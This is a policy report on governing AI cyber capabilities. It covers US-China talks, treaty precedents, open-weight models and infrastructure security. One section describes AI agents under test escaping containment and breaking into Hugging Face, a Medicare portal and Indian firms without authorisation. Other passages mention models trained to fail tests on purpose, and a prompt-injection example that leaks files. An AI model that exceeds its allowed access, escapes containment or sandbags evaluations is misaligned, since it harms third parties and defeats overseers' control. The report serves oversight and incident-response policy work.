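When the statement was issued, the US export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was still in force. Six officials, two of them American, were therefore advising organisations to use AI for defence while those organisations could not use two of the strongest models available. In the statement, the US does not promise to consult the other four governments before the next such order. If five countries that routinely share intelligence have not agreed on consultation, a wider group will find it harder.

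### The talks between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States have the most to negotiate over, because they produce almost all frontier models. Their talks in autumn 2026 moved quickly but settled few issues.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25–26 September | Both governments announce a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other |
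| 10 November | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says he expects the two sides to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release |
| 16 November | The US Commerce Department restricts remote access to some advanced chips and servers |
| 19 November | Presidents Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen. Xi calls for coordination on AI safety, and Trump tells a regional summit that he opposes global AI regulation |
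| 20 November | Trump announces "joint guardrails" with Xi |

The two governments gave the dialogue different names. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November", and China's State Council as announcing an "AI Dialogue" that would next meet in November. The names differ mostly because of Trump's preferred vocabulary, and the announcements match in substance.

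Bessent's expectation matters most for a cyber threshold. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him telling an audience in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". If the two countries exchanged testing methods, each would at least understand what the other meant by a dangerous model, even if they didn't agree on where the threshold should be or what should happen above it.

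The Shenzhen meeting produced less than that. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported pledges of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reported that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump rejected global rules that he said could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The "joint guardrails" came a day later, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that nobody had announced what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

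Trump's two statements are compatible if he opposes multilateral rules but accepts a deal with Xi. Such a deal would suit both leaders, since they would not have to share control with the countries that depend on American and Chinese models.

Bessent also described an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included it. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or decided which operations count as major. The understanding might cover an army unit that let an AI agent shut down a power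 grid, but an intelligence agency that used the same agent to plant access for later use could call the operation espionage rather than military action.

The incident channel is the most concrete result. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, Washington could tell Beijing that it was an accident before Chinese officials mistook it for an attack. But neither country would have to use the channel when a model crossed a threshold, because a high test score isn't an incident.

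The talks also take place amid considerable mistrust. In September the NSA (2026), the FBI and CISA accused Chinese companies of using distillation to copy the abilities of American models on an industrial scale. American officials may reasonably worry that sharing details of their tests would help these companies improve their models. The two leaders are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

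### Why agreement is hard, and what older treaties suggest

A ban on possessing a model above the threshold would disarm defenders as well as attackers. Governments also want the models for their own espionage and defence. They keep their best tests secret, so one government can't easily check another's claim that a model is safe. And a country that signed an agreement could keep a stronger model on an intelligence agency's servers without anyone abroad noticing. According to the UN Today essay, verification is "close to impossible", which makes a comprehensive treaty unrealistic.

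Negotiators have dealt with similar problems before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Each side estimated the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves, but explosions produce stronger waves in some kinds of rock than in others, so an estimate could be wrong by a factor of two. During the 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, while many seismologists thought the tests were within the limit. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. New inspection rules followed, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

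AI testing closely resembles this. UK AISI's ten-run results also leave a wide range of possible values around any threshold, and joint measurements could show whether two countries' tests give similar scores. The 1974 treaty let both sides keep their weapons, and an AI agreement could likewise restrict the public release of dangerous models without restricting governments' own models. The United States and China could both gain from that, since ransomware gangs attack hospitals in many countries, but it would not address attacks by the two governments.

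The comparison with nuclear testing fails because a large nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries, but a company can train and test a model without producing any signal that reveals how well it hacks. Inspectors might be able to monitor the data centres and chips that very large training runs need, but they would learn about computing power, not hacking ability.

Secret tests are a more manageable problem. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment that could check plutonium from weapons inside a closed container. Inspectors saw only a green or red light, so they could confirm that the container held at least an agreed amount without learning how the weapon worked. A sealed computer could similarly run one country's secret tests on another country's model and report only whether the model passed. Both governments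 would have to trust the computer, however, and the nuclear equipment never came into routine use. A developer can also train a model to fail a test on purpose, a difficulty that does not arise with plutonium.

Aviation offers a more optimistic precedent. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognise one another's airworthiness certificates if the standards behind them meet an agreed minimum. The convention excludes military, customs and police aircraft. Countries with very different interests joined, although the Soviet Union did not do so until 1970, more than 20 years after the system began. The UN Today essay cites early aviation as a model for building rules gradually but warns that AI allows "a few years at best".

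Aviation also has an enforcement method that AI lacks. A country can bar foreign aircraft from its airspace, so an airline that wants to fly there has to meet its standards. But the country can't keep out an attacker who uses a model it never approved.

### Countries that depend on foreign models

Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, and that all 50 top-ranked models come from those two countries. Other countries rely on foreign companies and the governments that can give those companies orders.

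The June export order made this theoretical worry a practical one. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to both Anthropic models without warning and usually had no contractual remedy. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. The first exemptions went to American institutions, and foreign organisations had to wait. Woodward and Rogoyski expect producing countries to use such exemptions in diplomacy, for example by offering access in return for limits on cooperation with China. They note that the United Arab Emirates has already accepted similar terms for American chips and data centres.

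A dependent country may also face attackers who still have capable models. Criminals can use stolen accounts or downloaded weights whatever an export order requires, while a hospital in the same country obeys its supplier's terms. This is the strongest part of Woodward and Rogoyski's case. It would be weaker if models mattered little to defence, and they concede that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords. They think a pound spent today on securing a poor country's infrastructure would almost certainly protect it more than a pound spent on training a model.

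There are other reasons not to generalise too much from June. Anthropic restored access in under three weeks, and American companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them an incentive to lobby against another order. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that June was a single case but argue that governments tend to reuse powers that have worked. In July the Commerce Department reminded Congress that it still had such tools, which supports their argument.

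### National models and guaranteed access

Few countries could keep up by building their own models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and that single runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The EU plans data centres with about 100,000 processors each, compared with some 550,000 at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. The processors would still be imports, and about 70% of the national AI projects that one index tracks have a foreign partner, usually an American one.

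A determined government that aims lower can build something like last year's best model, because the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of ability roughly halves every eight months. Such a model is good enough for sorting security logs, reviewing code and prioritising patches. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic computing centres running open or licensed models for government and infrastructure would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. They advise governments to store the weights themselves, because a hosted service can disappear as easily as a foreign model. The largest open models need considerable hardware. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3.

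National models would not help to govern the threshold, however. A country that built a frontier model would have its own developer to protect and its own intelligence agency wanting to use the model, so one more government would have reasons to resist a strict threshold.

Guaranteed access would cost less. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that dependent countries negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if a producing country cuts them off. They also want developers to keep serving allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders when a government restricts everyone else. If that exception had existed in June, European power companies might have kept access to Mythos 5 while the government investigated the bypass in Fable 5. But each added user increases the chance of theft or misuse, as the reported break-in through an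 Anthropic contractor in April suggests, so members would need common rules for vetting people and securing accounts.

The value of a guarantee depends on the country that gives it. The United States degraded the GPS signal for civilian users until 2000, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski think assurances about AI will be even less credible, because private companies own the models and have obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to governments.

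### Shared tests and common thresholds

Shared testing is the most practical proposal because it solves a technical problem as well as a political one. Ten runs by one institute leave a model's true success rate very uncertain, but ten institutes that each ran the same test ten times could pool 100 results and estimate the rate much more precisely. They would have to use the same tools and the same limit on computation for their results to be comparable. They might learn more if each built its own simulated network, so that the results did not depend on one layout.

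The UN Today essay proposes that major powers agree on thresholds, risk categories and evaluation standards, and share mechanisms for reporting incidents. Governments could agree on a threshold more easily if they didn't also have to agree on what happens when a model crosses it. They could choose a simple trigger for closer examination, such as a single completed takeover of a simulated company network, and let each country decide whether to warn its hospitals, question the developer or restrict sales. At the pace of improvement that UK AISI has measured, a numerical threshold that took two years to negotiate would be out of date, so governments would do better to agree on who can update it and how often.

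### What a small coalition could do alone

A group without the United States or China could start by combining its members' existing powers and expertise. The EU has legal powers over developers but is short of staff, while Britain has expert testers but cannot make developers cooperate. The Commission can bring in outside experts to evaluate models, so it could try to appoint specialists from UK AISI. Developers might object to a non-EU government agency seeing confidential material, and Britain might not want to risk the goodwill that gets it early access to models.

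Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and other countries could accept the evaluation results and act on them under their own laws. Developers would have a reason to cooperate if one evaluation satisfied ten governments. Participating governments could also require public hospitals, utilities and agencies to buy only from developers that submit their models for testing. They would not need a treaty for this. Several Wassenaar members put export controls on quantum computers without a new agreement.

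A developer might respond by launching late in those countries or not at all. It would lose revenue, but the coalition's hospitals would be left without a strong defensive tool, so a small group should be wary of threats it doesn't want to carry out. The coalition has some other leverage. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the Dutch company ASML leads the world in the lithography machines used to make advanced chips. Withholding those machines over a model test would be far out of proportion, but the mutual dependence could help the coalition negotiate guaranteed access.

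The coalition could also prepare for models it can't control. If its testers found that a new model could take over weakly defended networks, they could warn every member's water and power companies the same day and advise them on what the model exploited. They would not need the developer's permission if the public can use the model. Small countries could share a computing centre that ran stored models for defenders if a supplier cut them off. If ten countries split a $200 million centre equally, each would pay $20 million. They would have to decide in advance who gets priority when several are under attack at once.

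The coalition could not stop a release in California or Beijing. It also could not examine a model that a foreign developer kept entirely in-house unless the developer agreed.

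## Open-weight and unreleased models

Most rules on frontier models take effect when a company releases a model or sells access to it. They work best if the developer can still restrict the model after that point and the model could do no harm before it. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot restrict copies that others have downloaded. Also, in 2026, models that companies were still testing broke into the systems of several outside organisations.

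### How far open-weight models trail

UK AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, based on two kinds of test. On 70 narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On simulated networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. The institute trusts the second result less because it has fewer networks than tasks and can't tell whether a model stalls from a lack of hacking skill or an inability to keep a long plan going.

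Moonshot, a company in Beijing, released a stronger model, Kimi K3, on 16 July. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Moonshot then published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The table gives the institutes' results, with the closed models' ExploitBench average from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

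| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full runs of The Last Ones | None | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

ExploitBench also records how far each attack gets. The leading closed models ran code of their choice on the target, the most serious outcome, in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

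The closed models ran with their safeguards off, so these results overstate the gap an ordinary criminal would find between them and Kimi K3. A paying customer of OpenAI or Anthropic gets a model that blocks much of this work, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests.

How far Kimi K3 trails also depends on the threshold. If the threshold is one complete run of The Last Ones, Mythos Preview had crossed it by 7 April and Kimi K3 by 16 July, 100 days later. Measured by average progress, Kimi K3's 17 steps are close to Opus 4.6's 16, which puts Kimi K3 about five months behind. If the threshold is running code on the target in ExploitBench, Kimi K3 has not crossed it, so nobody can yet measure the lag.

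One success in ten attempts is a weak result, and the true rate could be from under 1% to about 45%. But attackers can repeat attempts cheaply. UK AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. If Kimi K3 costs as much to run as GLM-5.2 and succeeds 10% of the time, an attacker could make 22 attempts for about $1,000 and have a 90% chance of at least one success. On a real network, some of the failed attempts would set off alarms.

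The lag is shorter than the six to ten months that the institute measured through most of 2025, but open models may be no closer in ability. In late 2025 the institute estimated that the length of task a frontier model could complete was doubling every eight months. At that rate, a model six to ten months behind could complete tasks 42% to 59% as long as the frontier model could. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a model four to seven months behind could complete tasks 36% to 55% as long. On this rough calculation, a defender with the newest closed model has at least as large an advantage as before, but attackers can download a model of the same ability sooner.

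### From April to November

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, a comparable one should have become available to download between 7 August and 7 November. Under the older estimate, the range would be October 2026 to February 2027.

The early end of the range passed without an open-weight model catching up. Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model in the joint assessment, was still well below the closed frontier when the institutes updated their results on 12 August. UK AISI had cautioned that its estimate might not apply to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were unusually large jumps. October's Frenos study, which did not name the models it tested, also found the best open-weight model far behind the three strongest frontier models. A regulator could use the estimate to set a deadline for preparations, but should not treat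 it as a forecast of when a particular model will appear.

Even seven months may be too short for repairs. By 22 May, 45 days after the announcement, maintainers had patched 75 of the estimated 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software. At that pace they would have fixed about 200 by 7 August and about 360 by 7 November, leaving about 170 open. The pace may have changed, and Anthropic kept reporting new flaws, so the actual backlog could be smaller or larger.

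A regulator has the most options before the developer publishes the weights. It can ask the developer to wait or to publish a weaker version. The European Commission could also request a restriction under the AI Act if the model is on the EU market. California could demand only a report, and the US voluntary framework excludes open models. A developer in China might ignore all of these authorities.

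Once the weights are public, the Commission could still ask the developer to take down its own copy, and hosting sites might remove theirs. Removing them would inconvenience law-abiding users more than criminals, who could keep a copy or get one elsewhere. Officials would do more good by telling hospitals and utilities what the model can exploit and pressing software makers to finish their patches.

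They could also look at who rents out computing power. Few criminals own the 64 processors that Kimi K3 needs, so many would have to rent them or use stolen cloud accounts. Cloud companies could be required to verify large customers and investigate reports of attacks from their machines. These checks will become less effective as smaller models catch up. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability keeps halving about every eight months, a job that needs 64 processors today would need about 16 in 16 months.

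### The case for open weights

Defenders have good reasons to want models they can download. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patient records, or a list of its security weaknesses, to a supplier. It can adapt the model to its own systems, and no provider can change or discontinue the model. Researchers need weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of UK AISI's. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its defence, according to The Decoder.

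Open weights also protect users from decisions made elsewhere. A foreign bank that relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight in June, whereas a bank with a downloaded model would have kept working. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend open models as a hedge, but warn that they are more politically exposed than people assume. Chinese companies now lead in open models. A European utility that builds on one no longer depends on Washington for access, and nobody can take away the copy it has. But it may need Beijing to allow the release of the next version, and its own government may object to a Chinese model in a power station.

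Against this, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) repeats the standard objection that users can remove the guardrails. The loss of monitoring may matter even more. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's coding agent had done an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The company could see this because the attackers were using its service. If they had run a downloaded model on their own machines, no developer could have noticed. Even with monitoring, a few of the intrusions succeeded, as Woodward and Rogoyski note.

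Both sides of the debate over open-weight models are partly right because they tend to have different models in mind. Much of everyday defence consists of sorting security logs and reviewing code, which don't require a model that can take over a company network, so open release is easy to justify below the threshold. Above it, the benefit to defenders has to outweigh the risks of a release that nobody can reverse, and this is hard to show while hundreds of known flaws remain unpatched.

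A developer could give vetted defenders access to such a model and delay publishing its weights until the most serious flaws the model finds have been fixed. Unvetted small organisations would have to wait. The delay would achieve little if another developer published an equally capable model in the meantime, and there would then be little reason to continue it. UK AISI thinks that no current approach guarantees safety but that several together, including changes to training and outside audits, could reduce the risk.

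### Break-ins by models under test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models with reduced safeguards when they left an environment the company believed was isolated. They entered parts of its internal research systems and then reached Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the incident was caused mainly by an internal-only research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

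Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the incident had happened during one of its model evaluations.

Fuller accounts followed on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 37-page report by OpenAI and a 91-page analysis by two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had asked to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed earlier signs of its models breaking out of test environments, and that its agents had also got into other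 third parties' systems. The independent analysis therefore did not cover most of the period when OpenAI could have prevented the breach.

Much of the press coverage described the models as having gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski object that this draws attention away from people's decisions to reduce the safeguards and rely on inadequate isolation. They also think regulators focus too much on the terms of a model's release and too little on how companies contain it. The breach is strong evidence for that view, because the research model was not for release and a rule that took effect at release would never have applied to it.

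Australia was affected too. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026), a security-company executive, writes that an AI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and that Australia learned of it 84 days later.

On 15 October CERT-In, the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, announced that AI developers had told it about similar cases in India. Their agents had exploited ordinary security failings to reach the live systems of several organisations during research and testing, and had read business records, including personal data. Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* reports that none of the organisations had detected the access. CERT-In did not name the developers, models or victims, or give the number of records, according to Financial Express' *How rogue AI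 agents accessed Indian business records*.

### Who had to be told

No law clearly required the developers to disclose any of these cases.

| Case | How it came out | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face published it on 16 July, and OpenAI on 21 July | Data-protection law may have required Hugging Face to notify people whose data the agents saw. California's SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report |
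| Medicare portal | Australia heard 84 days later | Australian privacy law puts the duty on whoever holds the data |
| Indian organisations | Developers told CERT-In, which published an advisory on 15 October | Indian organisations have six hours from noticing an incident. CERT-In called the developers' reports voluntary |

These laws mostly require victims to report, and only once they know. The six-hour limit described in NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* therefore had no effect on organisations that had noticed nothing. The developers had the information but no clear obligation to share it.

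SB 53 places a reporting duty on developers, but a break-in that injures nobody probably does not trigger it. The EU code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious breaches, but it is disputed whether that deadline covers a model that is not on the market, and whether the AI Act applies to internal use. If a five-day rule had covered the Medicare case and the developer had known at once, Australia would have heard 79 days earlier.

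But the developer may not have known at once. In the Indian cases, the developers discovered what their agents had done only when they reviewed their own activity. A deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident gives companies a reason not to look. A useful law would also require developers to check their test records regularly, and to tell the victim as well as the government.

CERT-In has recommended much of this but has not made it compulsory. It advises developers to notify the agency and the affected organisation promptly. The Indian Express article *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data* reports that CERT-In also wants agents to stop automatically when they touch someone else's system, and an independent person to have the authority to halt or restart them.

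*The new rules of cybersecurity* (Tyagi and Chandola, 2026) proposes that Indian regulators require security assessments of AI systems in critical sectors before deployment and after major updates. This would help a bank that installs an AI agent, but it would not cover a model being tested in a foreign laboratory. The paper also suggests common standards for classifying and reporting AI incidents, which would be more useful in such cases if they applied to developers abroad.

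### What counts as a control incident

The US government has addressed this stage of development more directly. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. In *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, gHale (2026) notes that these practices are especially relevant to undeployed models and models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's research model fell into both categories.

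In a control incident, an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions, which neither its operator nor an attacker directed, and breaks the operator's rules or security measures. These rules can be "explicit or implicit", so entering Hugging Face can count even if the developer never told the agent to stay out. An incident counts even if it affected no one outside the company. A near-miss is an event that stops just short of an incident but carried a foreseeable risk of becoming one.

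An ordinary cybersecurity incident is defined by what happens to the target. Federal law uses the term for an event that jeopardises information or a computer system without lawful authority, or that breaches security policies. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the trouble. Many events are both, but some are only one or neither:

| Event | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
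|---|---|---|
| An agent under test enters another company's server without instructions | Yes | Yes |
| A criminal directs a downloaded model to break into a hospital | Yes | No |
| An attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent follows them and leaks files | Yes | No |
| An agent moves factory equipment in a way its operator had ruled out | Not necessarily | Yes |
| A model scores above a cyber threshold in a properly contained test | No | No |

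The second row shows why this definition can't help with open-weight models. Most of the danger from these models comes from people who intend harm, and the models follow their instructions.

Developers still have a good deal of discretion. The agencies do not define "significant" and list severity scores as an area for future work, so for now each company decides how serious an event must be to qualify. "Uninstructed" can also be hard to judge. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that OpenAI's models did what the company had told them to do, which was to find complex paths through a computer system. The agencies' definition supports the opposite view, since an instruction to attack a test network does not direct an agent to attack a stranger's. But when a task is vague, the main evidence of what it meant will come from the company that wrote it.

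Under the practices, developers should assess the risks of a training run or evaluation beforehand and start only when their leaders are satisfied. They should give agents no more access than the task requires and assume that agents will find any weakness left open. The agencies single out channels through which an agent could copy model weights, which is sensible because a stolen model is as hard to recall as a published one.

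According to the National Law Review, a company should respond to an incident by preserving the evidence, shutting down the agents involved and pausing similar ones. Before restarting, it should confirm that its improved controls would have caught the original event, for instance by replaying it. It should also notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including systems it used only to reach the final target.

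The document separates reports to the government that the law already requires from voluntary ones. A company should first meet any existing obligation to report to CISA or law enforcement. It may then send details of control incidents and near-misses to NIST's testing centre, CAISI, and to the NSA, with an explanation of why the agent acted as it did. Officials would learn the most about unreleased models from these voluntary reports, which no rule requires companies to send.

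The document lists notifying victims among its ten practices, so Parnes's complaint that it leaves them exposed is a little harsh. But the guidance is for organisations that build, test or deploy agents. It gives a victim such as a hospital no right to be told, and little help in recognising an agent that has broken in without anyone directing it to.

The AI incident response practices issued by NIST, NSA and CISA are voluntary, but they could still acquire some legal force. The National Law Review expects the document's definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits, and its practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct. A company that had ignored them would then have more trouble convincing a court that it had been careful. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, members of a NIST consortium commented on the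 practices before publication, so a developer would find it harder to dismiss them as unrealistic.

NIST's 2 November notice, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists updating the agency's main incident-response guide among the next steps. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST also plans further discussions with developers about long tests of highly capable agents. It cannot penalise developers that disregard its guidance.

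## Protecting infrastructure instead of regulating models

Rules for the targets of cyberattacks avoid most of the difficulties of regulating models. A well-defended hospital is safer whether the attacker pays for an American model, downloads a Chinese one or uses no AI at all. Governments have also for years required power companies and banks to secure their computers. If these duties worked well enough, it might not matter much that nobody governs the models.

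A wave of attacks on American water systems in July 2026 is good evidence for this view. TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security* describes a study by the security firm Securin, which found that more than 30 Minnesota systems lost control of equipment within two days and that similar incidents occurred in at least 12 states. *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers had breached more than 100 water utilities by October. They could use weak passwords and poorly secured connections instead of conventional software exploits. Restrictions on frontier models would not have kept out attackers who could log in with a default password.

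The attacks also show how weak many operators' defences still are. How much governments require of operators varies greatly between countries and sectors.

### What operators already have to do

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers 11 sectors, including energy, water, health and finance. Operators in many of them must report a cyberattack to the government within 12 hours if it significantly disrupts an essential service, and within 72 hours if the effect is smaller. Operators of power, water and certain other assets must also maintain a risk-management programme that follows a recognised cybersecurity framework.

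One of the frameworks operators can choose, the Essential Eight, calls for patching critical flaws in internet-facing services within 48 hours. But the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, designed it for ordinary office networks, not for the controllers that run pumps and breakers. If an operator cannot or will not deal with a serious attack, the government can order it to act and, as a last resort, send the Directorate's staff into its systems.

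Australia's financial regulators add their own rules. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, gives them 72 hours to report a serious security incident and 10 business days to report a serious weakness that they do not expect to fix promptly. The second duty suits AI-discovered flaws unusually well because it applies before any attack. The corporate regulator can also go to court, and in 2022 it won a case against RI Advice, a financial advice company, over its poor management of cyber risks.

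In the United States, an operator's duties depend heavily on its sector:

| | Australia, power and water | US high-voltage grid | US drinking water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standard | Risk programme built on a recognised framework | Detailed mandatory standards | No binding technical standard |
| Time to patch | Depends on the framework | 35 days to assess a patch, then 35 to install it or adopt a plan to reduce the risk | None |
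| Time to report an attack | 12 or 72 hours | One hour | 72 hours, under a rule that a 2022 law tells CISA to write |
| Recovery | Programme must limit the impact of hazards | Operators must write and test recovery plans | Emergency plan, for systems serving more than 3,300 people |

The grid standards leave out most local distribution networks, and the 3,300-person cutoff leaves out roughly four-fifths of community water systems. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. Three states and two industry groups sued, an appeals court blocked the policy, and the agency withdrew it. At the start of summer 2026, water systems therefore had much lighter cybersecurity duties than electric utilities.

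### From a discovered flaw to a repaired plant

One of the flaws Anthropic's models found is in open62541, an open-source implementation of a protocol that industrial machines use to exchange data. Anthropic rates the flaw as high severity on its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Several organisations have to act in turn before a water company is safe from a flaw like this.

AI has helped both attackers and defenders find flaws faster. Checking that a candidate flaw is real slows defenders much more than attackers, because an attacker needs only one flaw that works and can test it by trying it. Anthropic pays six outside firms to reproduce the flaws its models find. By 2 November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those reviewed.

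Anthropic also sent 3,225 reports without this outside check to maintainers of open-source projects, some of whom had asked for them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, went through 34 of the 45 reports he had received and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities. The 94.2% rate covers only findings that the firms reviewed, so maintainers can't use it to judge how reliable unchecked reports are.

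Maintainers then have to write a fix. Researchers usually keep a new flaw private for 90 days or until a patch is available, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. AI can save defenders a lot of time on fixes if they control the code. CyberScoop reported Anthropic's claim that business customers had used its Claude Security tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Volunteers working through a queue of reports from strangers are slower.

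Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, estimated that attackers took an average of five days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2023, down from 63 days in 2018 and 2019. AI is likely to shorten that time further. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on a similar task in ExploitBench, which supplies the patches.

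The open62541 fix would not protect the water plant until it was installed there. Each company that builds the software into a controller has to add the new version, test it and release an update. The water company has to know that its controller contains open62541, which many operators don't know about their own controllers, and then find a time to install the update without interrupting the supply. Some power stations stop for planned maintenance only once every year or two.

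Most data on how long it takes to install fixes comes from office technology. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in devices such as firewalls, and completely fixed only about 54% of them. Control systems probably take longer to fix. Securin found that 42% of the flaws in US water equipment had no fix, according to TechRadar. AI does little to speed up installation, because the main constraints are staff, spare equipment and permission to stop the plant.

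### How many of Glasswing's flaws have been fixed

By 2 November, maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or about 12%.

A broader count that includes Project Glasswing's partners gives a lower share of flaws patched. In October Anthropic announced that it and its partners had found more than 135,000 flaws and that over 9,300 patches had been released, about 7% of the number of flaws, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026). Only 33 organisations had supplied figures. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the partners found their flaws between April and July, so they had at least two months to fix them.

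VulnCheck's count of 217 fixes comes from Anthropic's public ledger, which probably lags behind the repairs because Anthropic withholds most details until a flaw's disclosure period ends. VulnCheck concluded that repairs had stalled because it found only 15 more fixes there since September. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported 421 fixes on Anthropic's dashboard around the start of September, and the total has since risen to 629, or roughly 100 fixes a month. At that pace, maintainers would need about three and a half years to clear the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

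The backlog is less alarming than its size suggests. Some of the unchecked reports will turn out to be mistakes. Among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and maintainers only 51.3%, according to Garrity. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) identified 442 published flaws that could be attributed to Anthropic, and reported known attacks using only two of them. Attackers may be exploiting others unnoticed, but there is no sign yet of mass exploitation.

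Neither count measures whether anyone is safer. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once maintainers release a fix, and notes that users may not have installed it.

### What computer-crime law adds

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to break into a computer without authorisation, whatever tool the attacker uses. A person who uses an AI model to shut down a water plant could face a long prison sentence, and the police can obtain warrants for his accounts and seize the servers he used.

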